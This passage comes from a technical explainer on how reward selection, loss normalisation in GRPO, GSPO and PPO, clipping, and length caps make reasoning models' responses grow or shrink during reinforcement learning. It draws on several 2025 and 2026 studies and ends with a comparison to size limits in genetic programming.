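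Accuracy fell as length rose, both over the whole dataset and on individual problems of varying difficulty, so the pooling effect can't fully explain why wrong responses are longer. The results for a single problem are fairly noisy, because a quarter of its 128 responses is only 32, and the standard error of their accuracy can be as high as 9 percentage points. Still, 128 responses give a much better estimate than the handful per problem in the earlier comparison.

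Wang's team thinks that early mistakes explain the pattern, because a model that starts badly keeps writing but rarely recovers. To test this, the researchers cut off wrong responses after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of their length and had the model continue from there. They compared the accuracy of these continuations with the accuracy of fresh attempts at the same problem. Accuracy tended to drop more when the model continued from a longer portion of the wrong response. For most wrong responses, accuracy had already dropped significantly after the first 20%.

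One pair of responses printed in the paper fits this explanation less well. The question is how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5. Both responses correctly find that these are the numbers $25n^2$ with $n$ from 1 to 8. The shorter one then gives the correct answer, 8. The longer one goes wrong only after this point, because the model checks its work by listing every square up to $45^2$, leaves out the divisibility condition and answers 44.

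The formula applies regardless of why long responses fail. If bad starts cause both the extra length and the wrong answers, length itself does no harm, but its covariance with correctness is still negative. Selecting correct responses makes bad starts rarer, which lowers average length. The cause would matter if a developer forced the model to stop earlier, because responses with bad starts would still be wrong.

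Selection can favor some behaviors that add length even when the covariance is negative. Wang and colleagues trained models to abandon an attempt and start again. They cut sampled responses at random points and had the model write several continuations from each. A continuation that reached an answer earned the usual 1 if correct and 0 if not, while one that restarted earned the estimated chance of success from a new attempt. If the model succeeds 20% of the time after a certain bad start and 50% of the time from scratch, restarting earns more on average than continuing.

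Under this reward, restarts rose from 0.5% of responses to over 30%, and accuracy improved more than with standard training on the same amount of generated text. A restart makes the response longer because the abandoned attempt stays in it. This is a special case, since the reward for restarting is an estimate of later success rather than a plain check of the answer. But it shows that training can favour a particular habit that adds length, even in models whose longer responses are generally less accurate.

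The 128-sample results come from models that had finished training, whereas R1-Zero started from a base model. A base model may often answer after too little working, so longer responses could be more accurate at first. As training continues, more of the remaining long responses might be ones where the model isn't making progress, and the covariance between length and correctness could turn negative. Wang's measurements are compatible with this sequence but don't test it, because they include no models from earlier in training.

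Researchers could directly test whether selecting correct answers explains changes in length, using the lengths and scores that GRPO's groups already supply. They would calculate the within-problem covariance between length and score at every step and compare it with the next change in mean length. Langdon made the same kind of comparison for evolved programs. If length kept rising while the covariance was zero or negative, selection for correct answers could not directly account for the growth.

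### The task can change the direction

If longer reasoning improves accuracy on some tasks but not others, the same model's responses should get longer in one training run and shorter in another. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) report such a case in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which takes both images and text, with GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization), a relative of GRPO that weights and clips each response as a whole rather than token by token.

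When the team trained the model only on ViRL39K, a set of questions about charts, diagrams and scientific subjects, its response length collapsed. When they added DAPO-MATH-17K, a set of mathematics problems with whole-number answers, its responses grew longer. They attribute this to the more complex reasoning that the mathematics problems require. This explanation fits the covariance formula, since working through more steps should help more with competition mathematics than with reading a value off a chart.

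But the comparison changed more than question difficulty. The researchers attached a blank image to each text-only problem so they could use it with this model. The mean length over a mixed training set can also rise because responses to the mathematics problems grow, even if responses to the image questions keep shrinking.

A larger complication is that GSPO, like GRPO, divides by response length. According to Liu, Yin and colleagues, this favours short responses when accuracy is high and long ones when it is low. Harder problems lower accuracy, so adding them could lengthen responses through the loss even if the within-problem covariance were zero. With all other settings equal, GRPO lengthened this model's responses and GSPO shortened them. The team's corrected version of GSPO also prevented the collapse. The image questions alone therefore can't explain the collapse, although the choice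 of data did affect whether responses lengthened or shortened under GSPO.

The reward also depended slightly on length, through a penalty that began at 3,584 tokens and reached 0.3 at the cap of 4,096. The penalty discourages growth, so it can't explain why responses grew after the researchers added mathematics. It would also have little effect on responses that were already becoming short.

Audio questions may be a more extreme case. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on 40,176 questions about sound recordings. Their baseline was ordinary GRPO for 400 steps, with 90% of the reward for a correct answer and 10% for the required format. They contrast their own method, which also scores the reasoning, with a "degenerate collapse" in reasoning length. In their example from the baseline, the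 model focuses on the most prominent word in the recording, justifies its choice in one line and gets the answer wrong.

One answer is weak evidence about average length. However, GRPO raised the baseline's accuracy from 65.2% to 75.2% on MMAU, a test of audio understanding, and from 56.7% to 62.2% on MMAR, which puts more weight on multi-step reasoning. If the baseline's reasoning did shrink to almost nothing, these gains did not depend on longer reasoning. Yu and colleagues point out that a model can answer some audio questions from accurate listening alone, and that additional reasoning on them increases the risk of hallucination.

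Selection can cause mean length to collapse only if longer responses are less accurate, as they would be if extra reasoning led the model to invent sounds that were not in the recording. If extra reasoning were merely useless, short and long responses would be equally accurate, the covariance between length and accuracy would be zero, and selection would not change mean length.

The audio run also had a cap of 1,024 tokens, a small penalty for moving away from the original model, and possibly a length preference in its loss, any of which could have shortened its responses. It differed from the mathematics runs in its starting model and question format too, so the difference in length can't be attributed to audio alone. The full method was not length-neutral, because its reward for good reasoning encouraged longer text and Yu's team added an explicit length penalty to limit this.

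## Length preferences inside the training loss

The covariance formula describes a training step that follows expected reward exactly, but the loss functions in actual training code often do not.

### GRPO's division by length

Leaving out the penalty for drifting from a reference model, GRPO maximizes

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)\right]$$

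where $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group and $A_i$ is the reward of rollout $y_i$ minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ compares a token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the rollout. *Clipping* removes the incentive to push this ratio beyond $1\pm\varepsilon$, so one batch cannot move the model too far.

At the first update on a new batch, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect. The gradient gives each token of rollout $i$ a weight of $A_i/|y_i|$. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, each token gets a weight of −0.01 in a 100-token answer and −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. For two correct answers of the same lengths with an advantage of +1, the weights are +0.01 and +0.001.

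The longer answer also has ten times as many tokens, so a lower weight per token does not by itself prove a preference for length. A standard identity settles the matter. For any score $f(y)$ that depends only on the response, the gradient of its expected value is $\mathbb{E}[f(y)\nabla\log\pi(y)]$. Setting aside the standard deviation and treating the baseline $B$ as fixed, GRPO's first update therefore follows

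$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R-B}{|y|}\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\right]=\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R-B}{|y|}\right]$$

In effect, the update replaces the reward with the advantage per token, so wrong answers score higher when they are longer and correct answers score higher when they are shorter. With a baseline of 0.25, a wrong answer scores −0.0025 at 100 tokens and −0.00025 at 1,000, while a correct answer scores 0.0075 at 100 tokens and 0.00075 at 1,000.

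### The exact gradient and Dr. GRPO

Liu and colleagues derive the gradient of expected reward to show that the loss should not divide by response length. The policy gradient is a sum with one term per token, and no step in the derivation turns this sum into an average.

Subtracting a baseline does not introduce a length preference either. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1 for any parameters, so $\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi(y)]$ is zero and a constant baseline contributes nothing on average. Dividing by length breaks this cancellation, because $\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi(y)/|y|]$ equals the gradient of the average of $1/|y|$ and is generally not zero. Without a baseline, a wrong answer with reward 0 would have no effect, and the division would only favour short correct answers over long correct ones. GRPO's incentive for long errors comes from combining the division with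 a baseline.

Dr. GRPO removes both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation:

$$J_{\text{Dr. GRPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\tilde A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\tilde A_i\Big)\right],\qquad \tilde A_i=R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R)$$

The group mean includes the rollout's own reward, so it is not strictly a fixed baseline. Liu and colleagues show that including this reward only shrinks the advantage by a constant factor compared with using the mean of the other rollouts. With 16 rollouts the factor is 15/16, which has the same effect as a slightly lower learning rate.

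In code, the correction divides each response's loss by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed in a response, instead of by the response's length. Fatemi and colleagues calculate that removing the divisor would make the loss roughly 1,000 to 30,000 times larger. A constant divisor avoids this without favouring any length.

The standard deviation isn't directly connected to length, but dividing by it changes how much each problem counts. The standard deviation is 0.24 if 1 of 16 rollouts is correct and 0.5 if 8 are, so the division gives the harder problem about twice the relative weight. If the loss is lengthening failures on hard problems, the extra weight strengthens that effect.

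PPO's objective, as its inventors wrote it, also adds up the tokens without dividing by length. Yet all five open-source implementations that Liu and colleagues examined in March 2025 did divide:

- TRL
- OpenRLHF
- verl
- SimpleRL-Zero
- Open-Reasoner-Zero

The last two are attempts to reproduce R1-Zero, and both reported growing responses. Their code departed from the PPO formula, so their results cannot show that responses grow under a neutral loss. Liu and colleagues suspect that dividing by length comes from pre-training, where developers pack text into sequences of one fixed length. Dividing is harmless there because the length is the same for every sequence.

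### The share of wrong answers

If GRPO lengthens errors and shortens correct answers, the net effect should depend on which are more common. The reason is more complicated than it looks, because GRPO gives rarer outcomes larger advantages. According to a formula from Fatemi and colleagues, when $k$ of $N$ rollouts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of $\sqrt{(N-k)/k}$ and each wrong one $-\sqrt{k/(N-k)}$. With 4 correct out of 16, these are +1.73 and −0.58. The advantages add up to +6.93 for the four correct rollouts and −6.93 for the twelve wrong ones, and the two totals also balance at any other accuracy.

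Balanced totals can still change the mean length because they act on different numbers of responses. Suppose failing attempts usually contain an early mistake, so training can change how long the model continues after such a mistake without changing its other responses. If one total adds 10 tokens to each failing attempt and the other removes 10 from each successful one, mean length rises by 5 tokens when 12 of 16 attempts fail and falls by 5 when 4 fail.

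These numbers are invented, and equal totals may not change length equally. The argument also works only if something in the text distinguishes failing attempts from successful ones before they end. If nothing does, and length is unrelated to correctness, the average advantage is zero at every length and the division causes no net change at any accuracy.

An experiment by Xiao, Gan and colleagues (2025) in *Fast-Slow Thinking for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* fits the predicted pattern. They sorted geometry problems from the Geometry 3K dataset by how often Qwen2.5-VL, a model that accepts images, solved them in eight attempts. About 35% were easy, with success rates of at least 75%, and 40% were hard, with rates of at most 25%. Training with GRPO on only the hard problems made responses much longer but barely improved accuracy, while training on only the easy ones made responses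 shorter and improved accuracy.

Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the division by length. Selection could produce the same result if extra reasoning helps more on hard problems. But when they explicitly rewarded longer or shorter correct answers, length changed a lot and accuracy only a little, which weakens the case for selection. Repeating the hard-only run with Dr. GRPO would distinguish between the two explanations.

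A high error rate does not guarantee that responses grow. Fatemi and colleagues trained a distilled R1 model on three sets of four AIME 2024 problems, which it initially solved 37.5%, 25% and 16% of the time. With both PPO and GRPO, responses got shorter as accuracy improved, even on the hardest set. Something else outweighed any lengthening from the loss in that model, plausibly the negative relation between length and correctness that Wang and colleagues measured in other trained models.

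### PPO's smoothing parameter

PPO can favour certain lengths even without the division. Its critic estimates the expected reward $V(s_t)$ from the text so far, and the error at each token is $\delta_t=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$. With a verifiable reward, $r_t$ is zero until the last token. PPO then calculates the advantage of each token from the errors that follow it:

$$A_t=\sum_{l\ge0}\lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

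The smoothing parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later errors. At 0.95, a common value, an error 100 tokens later counts for only 0.6% of its size.

Let $T$ be the length of a response and $D$ the last error, which is the final reward minus the critic's last estimate. Fatemi and colleagues prove that, for $\lambda<1$ and a long response, the average loss per token is proportional to

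$$-\frac{D}{T(1-\lambda)}+O\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{1-\lambda}\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest error at any earlier token. With $\lambda=0.95$ and $D=-0.5$, the first term is 0.01 at 1,000 tokens and 0.001 at 10,000. They conclude that PPO favours longer responses when the reward is negative and shorter ones when it is positive. At $\lambda=1$ the main term no longer depends on length, but the possible error grows in proportion to it.

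The proof doesn't fully support this conclusion. The main term shrinks as responses get longer, but the bound on the remaining error does not. At 10,000 tokens, the bound guarantees that the main term dominates only if the critic's estimate changes by less than 0.00005 per token. More importantly, a smaller loss on long responses does not by itself make the model write them, because training follows the gradient of the loss rather than its size.

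The gradient does point in the claimed direction, but for a simpler reason. Suppose the critic gives the same estimate throughout a response that is bound to fail, and the estimate is too high, so $D$ is negative. If the model stops now, the end token receives all of $D$. If it continues and fails 100 tokens later, the choice to continue receives only 0.6% of $D$, so the gradient favors continuing. When $D$ is positive, the gradient favors stopping, because stopping receives the full credit.

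This preference disappears if $\lambda$ is 1, or if the critic predicts the reward perfectly and $D$ is zero. Fatemi and colleagues argue that the critic tends to stay slightly wrong, because its estimates start near zero and a penalty on changing them too quickly keeps them from reaching the true value. Removing the division by length from PPO code therefore doesn't guarantee a length-neutral update.

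To see what happens when no response succeeds, researchers used PPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on four Olympiad problems that it had failed to solve in extensive sampling. Every response received a reward of −0.5, and the context limit was 20,000 tokens. Response length rose as the loss fell.

With a constant reward the exact gradient is zero, and there were no correct answers to reinforce, so selection cannot explain this growth. It very probably came from the update. The falling loss is weaker evidence than Fatemi and colleagues suggest, though, because under their formula any increase in length would lower the loss, whatever caused it. The run also doesn't separate the effect of $\lambda$ from the effect of dividing by length.

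GRPO behaved very differently on four unsolvable Olympiad problems, where responses soon shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. All advantages were zero, which left only the penalty for drifting from the original model. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that responses shrank because short ones incur a smaller penalty. That explanation seems incomplete, since shrinking this much is itself a large drift. The penalty and its gradient are also both zero when training starts from the original model, so something else must have started the change.

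### The dispute over the end token

Fatemi and colleagues agree with Liu and colleagues that GRPO lengthens wrong answers, but they reject the explanation. They object that when a response gets longer, the sum over its tokens grows along with the divisor. This is true of the loss. When every ratio is 1, averaging 1,000 copies of the advantage gives the same value as averaging 100. But training follows the gradient, and dividing by length does change how strongly the gradient pushes toward one length over another.

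They offer a theorem about the end token instead. The loss falls when the end token becomes less probable in a response with a negative advantage, or more probable in one with a positive advantage. They infer that a negative advantage is enough to encourage longer responses.

The theorem holds all earlier tokens fixed, so it leaves out half of the effect, because the loss also discourages every earlier choice to continue. To show how the two halves add up, suppose the model stops with probability 0.001 at every token, so its responses average 1,000 tokens, and it writes two wrong answers of 100 and 1,900 tokens, each with an advantage of −1. The table gives their effect on the log-odds of stopping, where a negative number means the model will stop later.

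| | 100 tokens | 1,900 tokens | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| End token | −0.999 | −0.999 | −1.998 |
| All other tokens | +0.099 | +1.899 | +1.998 |
| Total, as in Dr. GRPO | −0.900 | +0.900 | 0 |
| Total divided by length, as in GRPO | −0.0090 | +0.0005 | −0.0085 |

Without the division, the short failure makes stopping less likely and the long failure makes it more likely by the same amount. The effects also cancel on average over all the responses this model would write. With the division, the short failure gets much more weight than the long one, so the model learns to continue.

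This supports the explanation by Liu and colleagues. The end-token theorem does not depend on the divisor, so if the end token alone made incorrect responses longer, Dr. GRPO would lengthen them just as GRPO does. The length curves from corrected runs can test that. Fatemi and colleagues also rely on the divisor in their theorem about correct answers. They compare the gradients at the first token of two correct responses and find that the shorter one usually gets more reinforcement because the ratio of the lengths, which comes from the division by length, is below 1.

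### Giving every token the same advantage

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) make a broader criticism in *RL in Name Only?*, arguing that responses grow longer mainly because GRPO spreads one advantage evenly over all tokens. GRPO does not estimate which tokens helped, so a pointless check in a correct solution gets the same credit as the decisive step.

Spreading the advantage "evenly" across tokens can mean two different operations. Dr. GRPO gives every token the full advantage, as the exact gradient requires. This assigns credit noisily, because useless text is reinforced when it appears in successful responses and penalized when it appears in failures. Over many samples the two effects cancel, unless responses with such text are more or less accurate than others. GRPO gives each token a share of the advantage that shrinks with length, which creates the preference in the table. Samineni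 and colleagues sometimes name even splitting as the cause and sometimes even splitting combined with length scaling, but their detailed analysis depends on the scaling.

Their experiments compared GRPO with a simpler method that raises the probability of correct responses and can also lower the probability of wrong ones. They trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, with at most 1,024 tokens per response. When they trained on correct responses alone, response length stayed roughly constant. When they also used wrong responses, or used GRPO, wrong responses became shorter at first and then much longer, while correct ones grew slightly.

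Evenly distributed credit should not produce this difference by itself. For a single problem, the probabilities of a correct and a wrong answer add up to 1, so raising one lowers the other. With fixed weights and the exact gradient, training on only correct or only wrong responses moves the model in the same average direction. The difference must come from something else, such as division by length, several updates on the same rollouts, or sampling noise. Samineni and colleagues built all their methods on verl, one of the libraries on Liu and colleagues' list.

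The comparison of wrong answers is also uneven. Final accuracy was 54% with correct responses alone, 66% with both kinds and 71% with GRPO. When a model solves more problems, its remaining errors are mostly on harder ones, which may need longer responses anyway.

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) provide an indirect check in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on only correct or only wrong responses, first with standard GRPO and then without the length bias. They report accuracy rather than length, but they tested the models with a limit of 8,192 tokens as well as 32,768, and the tighter limit hurts models with longer responses more. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost under the tighter limit.

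| Training data and loss | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong responses, standard GRPO | 5.26 | 4.76 |
| Wrong responses, bias removed | 4.90 | 4.24 |
| Correct responses, standard GRPO | 3.75 | 2.41 |
| Correct responses, bias removed | 3.70 | 2.56 |

Training on wrong responses led to larger losses under both versions of GRPO. If these losses are a fair guide to length, the division explains only a small part of the difference between the two kinds of training. But they are a crude guide, because they depend only on responses that would have run past 8,192 tokens and been correct.

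### GSPO and LUSPO

GSPO, the relative of GRPO that shortened responses to image questions, replaces the separate token ratios with one ratio for the whole response:

$$J_{\text{GSPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\Big(s_iA_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(s_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)\right],\qquad s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

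Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that generated the rollouts. The exponent $1/|y_i|$ has the same effect as an explicit division by length, because differentiating $s_i$ turns the exponent into a factor in front of the sum over tokens. GSPO's gradient is therefore identical to GRPO's at the first update on a batch.

GRPO lengthened responses and GSPO shortened them in otherwise matching runs. The two methods start each batch with the same gradient, so the difference must come from later updates, when the importance ratios have moved away from 1 and clipping can take effect. Liu, Yin and colleagues used batches of 128 problems and mini-batches of 16, so the model had already been updated before it trained on most of each batch.

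Their explanation combines GSPO's clipping with the limits they chose for it. GSPO discards the gradient from every token in a clipped response, whereas GRPO discards it only from individual tokens. They also used *clip-higher*, a common setting that lets probabilities rise further than they can fall, and set the limits on the probability ratio at 0.0025 above 1 and 0.002 below it. A correct response is clipped when its ratio rises past the upper limit and a wrong one when its ratio falls past the lower limit, so wrong responses reach their limit sooner. Correct responses then dominate the gradient, and the hidden division by length favours the short ones.

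For instance, a group might have eight correct responses with advantages of +1 and eight wrong ones with advantages of −1. If clipping removes four wrong responses and one correct one, the remaining advantages add up to +3 instead of zero. Combined with the division, this surplus shortens responses even if length is unrelated to correctness. The explanation is plausible and consistent with the opposite trends, but a GSPO run with equal upper and lower clipping limits would test it more directly.

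LUSPO (Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization) multiplies each response's term by its length:

$$J_{\text{LUSPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}|y_i|\,\min\Big(s_iA_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(s_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)\right]$$

The extra $|y_i|$ cancels the factor from the exponent, so at the first update every token receives the full advantage, as in Dr. GRPO. LUSPO still divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. On validation problems, models trained with LUSPO produced responses about 1.5 times as long as those from models trained with GSPO.

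### Clipping after the correction

Multiplying by length also makes a surplus of correct responses less harmful. If clipping removes wrong responses regardless of their length, the surplus acts like a constant added to the advantages, and a constant cancels on average in the exact gradient. But clipping may depend on length. LUSPO limits the average change per token, so a longer response can change much more in total probability. At the upper limit of 1.0025, a 100-token response is about 1.3 times as probable as before, and a 1,000-token response about 12 times. However, a large change to a few tokens moves a short response's average more. It is therefore hard to predict which lengths clipping will affect most, and Liu, Yin and colleagues leave clipping out when they derive LUSPO's gradient.

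Another problem is that Dr. GRPO clips each token separately, so it can stop reinforcing a rare end token while still reinforcing common tokens that continue the response. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and a correct response ends where the end token had a probability of 0.01. Clipping stops reinforcing that token once its probability reaches 0.012. A token with a probability of 0.99 never reaches its upper limit, because the limit is above 1.

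In a wrong response, clipping stops discouraging the same end token once its probability falls to 0.008, whereas the routine token's probability would have to fall below 0.8. This limits how much an update can discourage a rare decision to stop. In correct responses, clipping has the opposite effect because it limits how much rare tokens can rise. The balance depends on the size and number of the updates and on how often the responses are correct. Clip-higher changes this balance by giving rare tokens in correct responses more room to rise. The same applies to a rare token such as "wait" that begins another check, so clipping could lengthen or shorten responses.

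Removing the division by length makes Dr. GRPO neutral toward length only while clipping is inactive. Sampling new rollouts for every update keeps clipping inactive, because all the ratios are then 1. This requires more sampling, which is often the slowest part of training.

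## Length caps as an unstated penalty

Even with a length-neutral loss, a length cap can favor shorter responses, because a response cut off before its answer scores 0 even if it was only a few hundred tokens from the right answer. Developers can't remove the cap, since a model that never produced the end token would keep generating forever.

A 0-or-1 reward still ignores length among responses that finish before the cap. But longer responses are less likely to finish, so their expected reward falls as they approach the cap.

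### How a cap reverses the covariance

Suppose a model's responses to one problem come in three lengths, and the longer ones are more accurate. The developer then caps responses at 8,000 tokens.

| Length without a cap | Share of responses | Correct without a cap | Correct with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 6,000 | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| 12,000 | 20% | 70% | 0% |

The 8,000-token cap makes training discourage longer reasoning, even though longer reasoning is just as useful as it was without the cap. Without the cap, the covariance of length and reward is +296, and selecting only the correct responses would raise mean length from 5,200 to about 5,700 tokens. With the cap, the longest responses stop at 8,000 tokens and receive no reward, so the covariance becomes −312 and the same selection would lower the mean from 4,400 to about 3,700 tokens.

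A cap can also discourage useful text in responses that would have finished within it. Suppose the model has an answer with a 70% chance of being correct. Another check would raise this to 80%, but it carries a 15% risk of hitting the cap. The chance of success with the check is therefore only 68% (0.85 × 0.8), so stopping gives a higher expected reward. Far from the cap, the same check would be worth making. The prompt doesn't normally indicate the cap, so the model may learn to check less in general.

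Format rewards add to the effect. R1-Zero weighted its accuracy and format rewards equally, so a wrong but finished response could earn half the maximum, while a response cut off mid-reasoning earned nothing. Under such a scheme, a cap discourages long responses even on problems the model never solves.

### R1-Zero and DeepScaleR

At about step 8,200 of R1-Zero's training, DeepSeek doubled the length cap from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the jumps in response length and performance at that point to this change. The only other scheduled change it mentions is a new reference model every 400 steps, and the nearest replacements would have been at steps 8,000 and 8,400.

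Mean length can jump in this way before the model learns anything. If 10% of responses had been stopping at 32,768 tokens and now ran to 50,000 on average, the mean would immediately rise by about 1,700 tokens. Some of those responses would reach a correct answer, raising the training score. Selection could then lengthen responses further, because long correct ones would now earn a reward.

The change of cap can't explain the growth in the first 8,200 steps, because the cap was constant then and could only have held length back.

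Luo, Tan and colleagues trained the DeepScaleR model from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on about 40,000 mathematics problems. To save computing time, they started with a cap of about 8,000 tokens, then raised it to 16,000 at step 1,040 and 24,000 at step 1,520. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong or badly formatted one.

The model card, *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview*, lists accuracy on AIME 2024 as rising from 22.9% to 33% under the first cap, from 33% to 43% under the second, and from 38% to 43% under the third. The third stage starts five points below the end of the second, so these figures don't show how much each increase in the cap contributed. The first stage starts at 22.9%, but Luo and colleagues report 28.8% for the same original model in their main comparison. The 8,000-token limit probably accounts for much of the difference.

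Response length initially fell during this training, and the finished model wrote less than the original. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Length Shift*, tested both models with a limit of 32,768 tokens. On AIME 2024, mean length fell from 15,498 to 9,430 tokens while accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.3%. On MATH500, mean length fell from 5,483 to 3,102 tokens and accuracy rose from 84.0% to 88.9%. Length on AIME 2024 fell less, from 13,088 to 9,983 tokens, for a 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model trained with a method called DAPO.

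Because of the cap, these results do not establish that a neutral reward shortens a verbose model's responses. The original 1.5-billion-parameter model's average AIME response was nearly twice as long as DeepScaleR's first cap, so training on problems of similar difficulty must have cut off many responses. The model would have learned to write less even if those responses were heading for correct answers.

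The cap probably mattered on easier problems too. The original model averaged fewer than 8,000 tokens on MATH500, but its wrong responses averaged more than 11,000 in Fatemi and colleagues' data. Those long failures could equally have come from bad starts, in which case selection would have removed them without any cap. A training run with a cap that almost no response reached would help separate the two explanations.

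### Explicit penalties for long responses

Some developers add a gradual penalty before the cap. DAPO, a variant of GRPO from 2025, includes a component called Overlong Reward Shaping, and Liu, Yin and colleagues kept a penalty for overlong responses in their LUSPO experiments. For a response of length $|y|$, their penalty is

$$R_{\text{overlong}}=\min\left\{0,\ 0.3\times\frac{(L_{\max}-L_{\text{buffer}})-|y|}{L_{\text{buffer}}}\right\}$$

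where $L_{\max}$ is the cap and $L_{\text{buffer}}$ is the length of the penalty zone before it. For text-only models these were 32,768 and 4,096 tokens. The penalty therefore begins at 28,672 tokens, reaches 0.15 at 30,720 and 0.3 at the cap.

The gradual penalty does not remove the sudden drop in reward at the cap. In these experiments, a correct answer earned 1 and following the required format earned another 0.5. A correct response just under the cap would earn about 1.2 after the penalty, while one cut off before its answer would earn about −0.3.

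The penalty probably applied to few responses. Even after LUSPO training, the two text models averaged 3,940 and 11,014 tokens on validation problems, far below 28,672. But when the penalty applies, even a small one can have a large effect, because both GSPO and LUSPO divide advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all eight responses to a problem are correct and only one is long enough to be penalized. That response's advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 0.3 or 0.01, because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the penalty. Without the penalty, all eight advantages would be zero.

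Wu and colleagues use the same effect deliberately in their Dynamic Outlier Truncation method, which applies only when all 32 responses to a problem are correct. It cuts off any response that is more than three standard deviations longer than the group's average, then scores it again. A response that loses its answer in the cut scores 0. If there is one such response, its advantage is about −5.6, and the others get about +0.18 each. The method cuts only about 0.5% of responses.

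They trained R1-Distill models of three sizes with this method, once with an ordinary cap of about 8,000 tokens and once with about 4,000, which tests the effect of the cap fairly directly. The table shows mean length and accuracy on AIME 2024, again with a test limit of 32,768 tokens.

| Model size | Before training | Cap of 8,000 | Cap of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 15,498 (30.0%) | 5,151 (52.2%) | 3,342 (43.1%) |
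| 7 billion | 13,088 (55.1%) | 4,903 (62.6%) | 2,958 (54.8%) |
| 32 billion | 10,299 (72.4%) | 4,151 (73.2%) | 2,622 (65.3%) |

The tighter cap made responses 35% to 40% shorter at every size. It also lowered accuracy by 8 to 9 percentage points, although the models had plenty of room to write longer responses during the test. They had learned to stop earlier, and some of the text they no longer wrote was evidently useful.

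Another option is to leave cut-off responses out of the update. This removes most of the penalty, but how much remains depends on whether those responses still count in the group's mean. Suppose a quarter of responses hit the cap and 60% of the rest are correct. Under the usual scoring, finished responses average 0.6 and cut-off ones 0, a difference of 0.6. If the developer still counts cut-off responses as zeros in the mean, the mean is 0.45. Finished responses then have an average advantage of 0.15, so the update still favours finishing, but less strongly. If the developer leaves cut-off responses out of the mean too, the average advantage of finished responses is zero.

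Even then, the update isn't fully neutral. A finished wrong answer has an advantage of −0.6, while a response that runs past the cap has no effect on the update. After a bad start, continuing to the cap is therefore better than giving a wrong answer. This resembles GRPO's bias toward long errors and could lengthen failed attempts.

### Shorter responses with a noisy verifier

A cap may also explain why responses shortened throughout training in one experiment. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) studied how well models learn when the verifier makes mistakes. They used GRPO to train Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B, which already wrote long reasoning, on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. The reward was the share of tests passed, or −0.25 if the response contained no properly marked code block. The training cap was 4,096 tokens.

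In the noisy runs, the researchers reversed every test result for a group of responses 10% of the time. Median response length fell in both models, and the curves were similar for clean and noisy rewards.

Plesner and colleagues suggest that shorter responses may help the models finish within the length cap. Early in training, they saw long, sometimes repetitive reasoning that hit the cap before reaching an answer, with many paragraphs starting with "Wait" or "Alternatively". They present this explanation only as a possibility because they did not measure how often responses hit the cap.

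The reward makes their suggestion plausible. A finished program that fails every test earns 0, while a response without code earns −0.25. The noise raised the average score of failing programs to 0.1 but left the −0.25 penalty unchanged, which slightly increased the advantage of finishing. The early improvement in test scores may also come partly from finishing more often, rather than from better programming.

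GRPO's division by length is another possible cause. The clean runs reached a score of about 0.88 on validation problems, and at high accuracy the division can shorten responses even without a cap. The similarity between the clean and noisy curves doesn't show which explanation is right. When every response contains code, reversing a whole group's results 10% of the time shrinks the average first update to 80% of its usual size without changing its direction. Any tendency in the clean run, whether from the tests or the division, should therefore appear in the noisy run too. Repeating the clean run with a much higher cap would be more informative.

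### Size limits in genetic programming

Researchers in genetic programming also limit program size or depth, usually to control bloat. McPhee, Jarvis and Crane noted in *On the Strength of Size Limits in Linear Genetic Programming* that such limits were common but that few researchers had examined their side effects in detail.

Dignum and Poli (2008), in *Crossover, Sampling, Bloat and the Harmful Effects of Size Limits*, found that a size limit can initially make programs grow faster. They first gave every program in the artificial ant problem the same fitness, so that only crossover and the limit could affect size. With limits of 25, 50 or 100 nodes, very short programs became more common than without a limit. Dignum and Poli had no mathematical model of this effect. It seems at odds with the purpose of a limit, since the search wastes time testing the same few short programs repeatedly.

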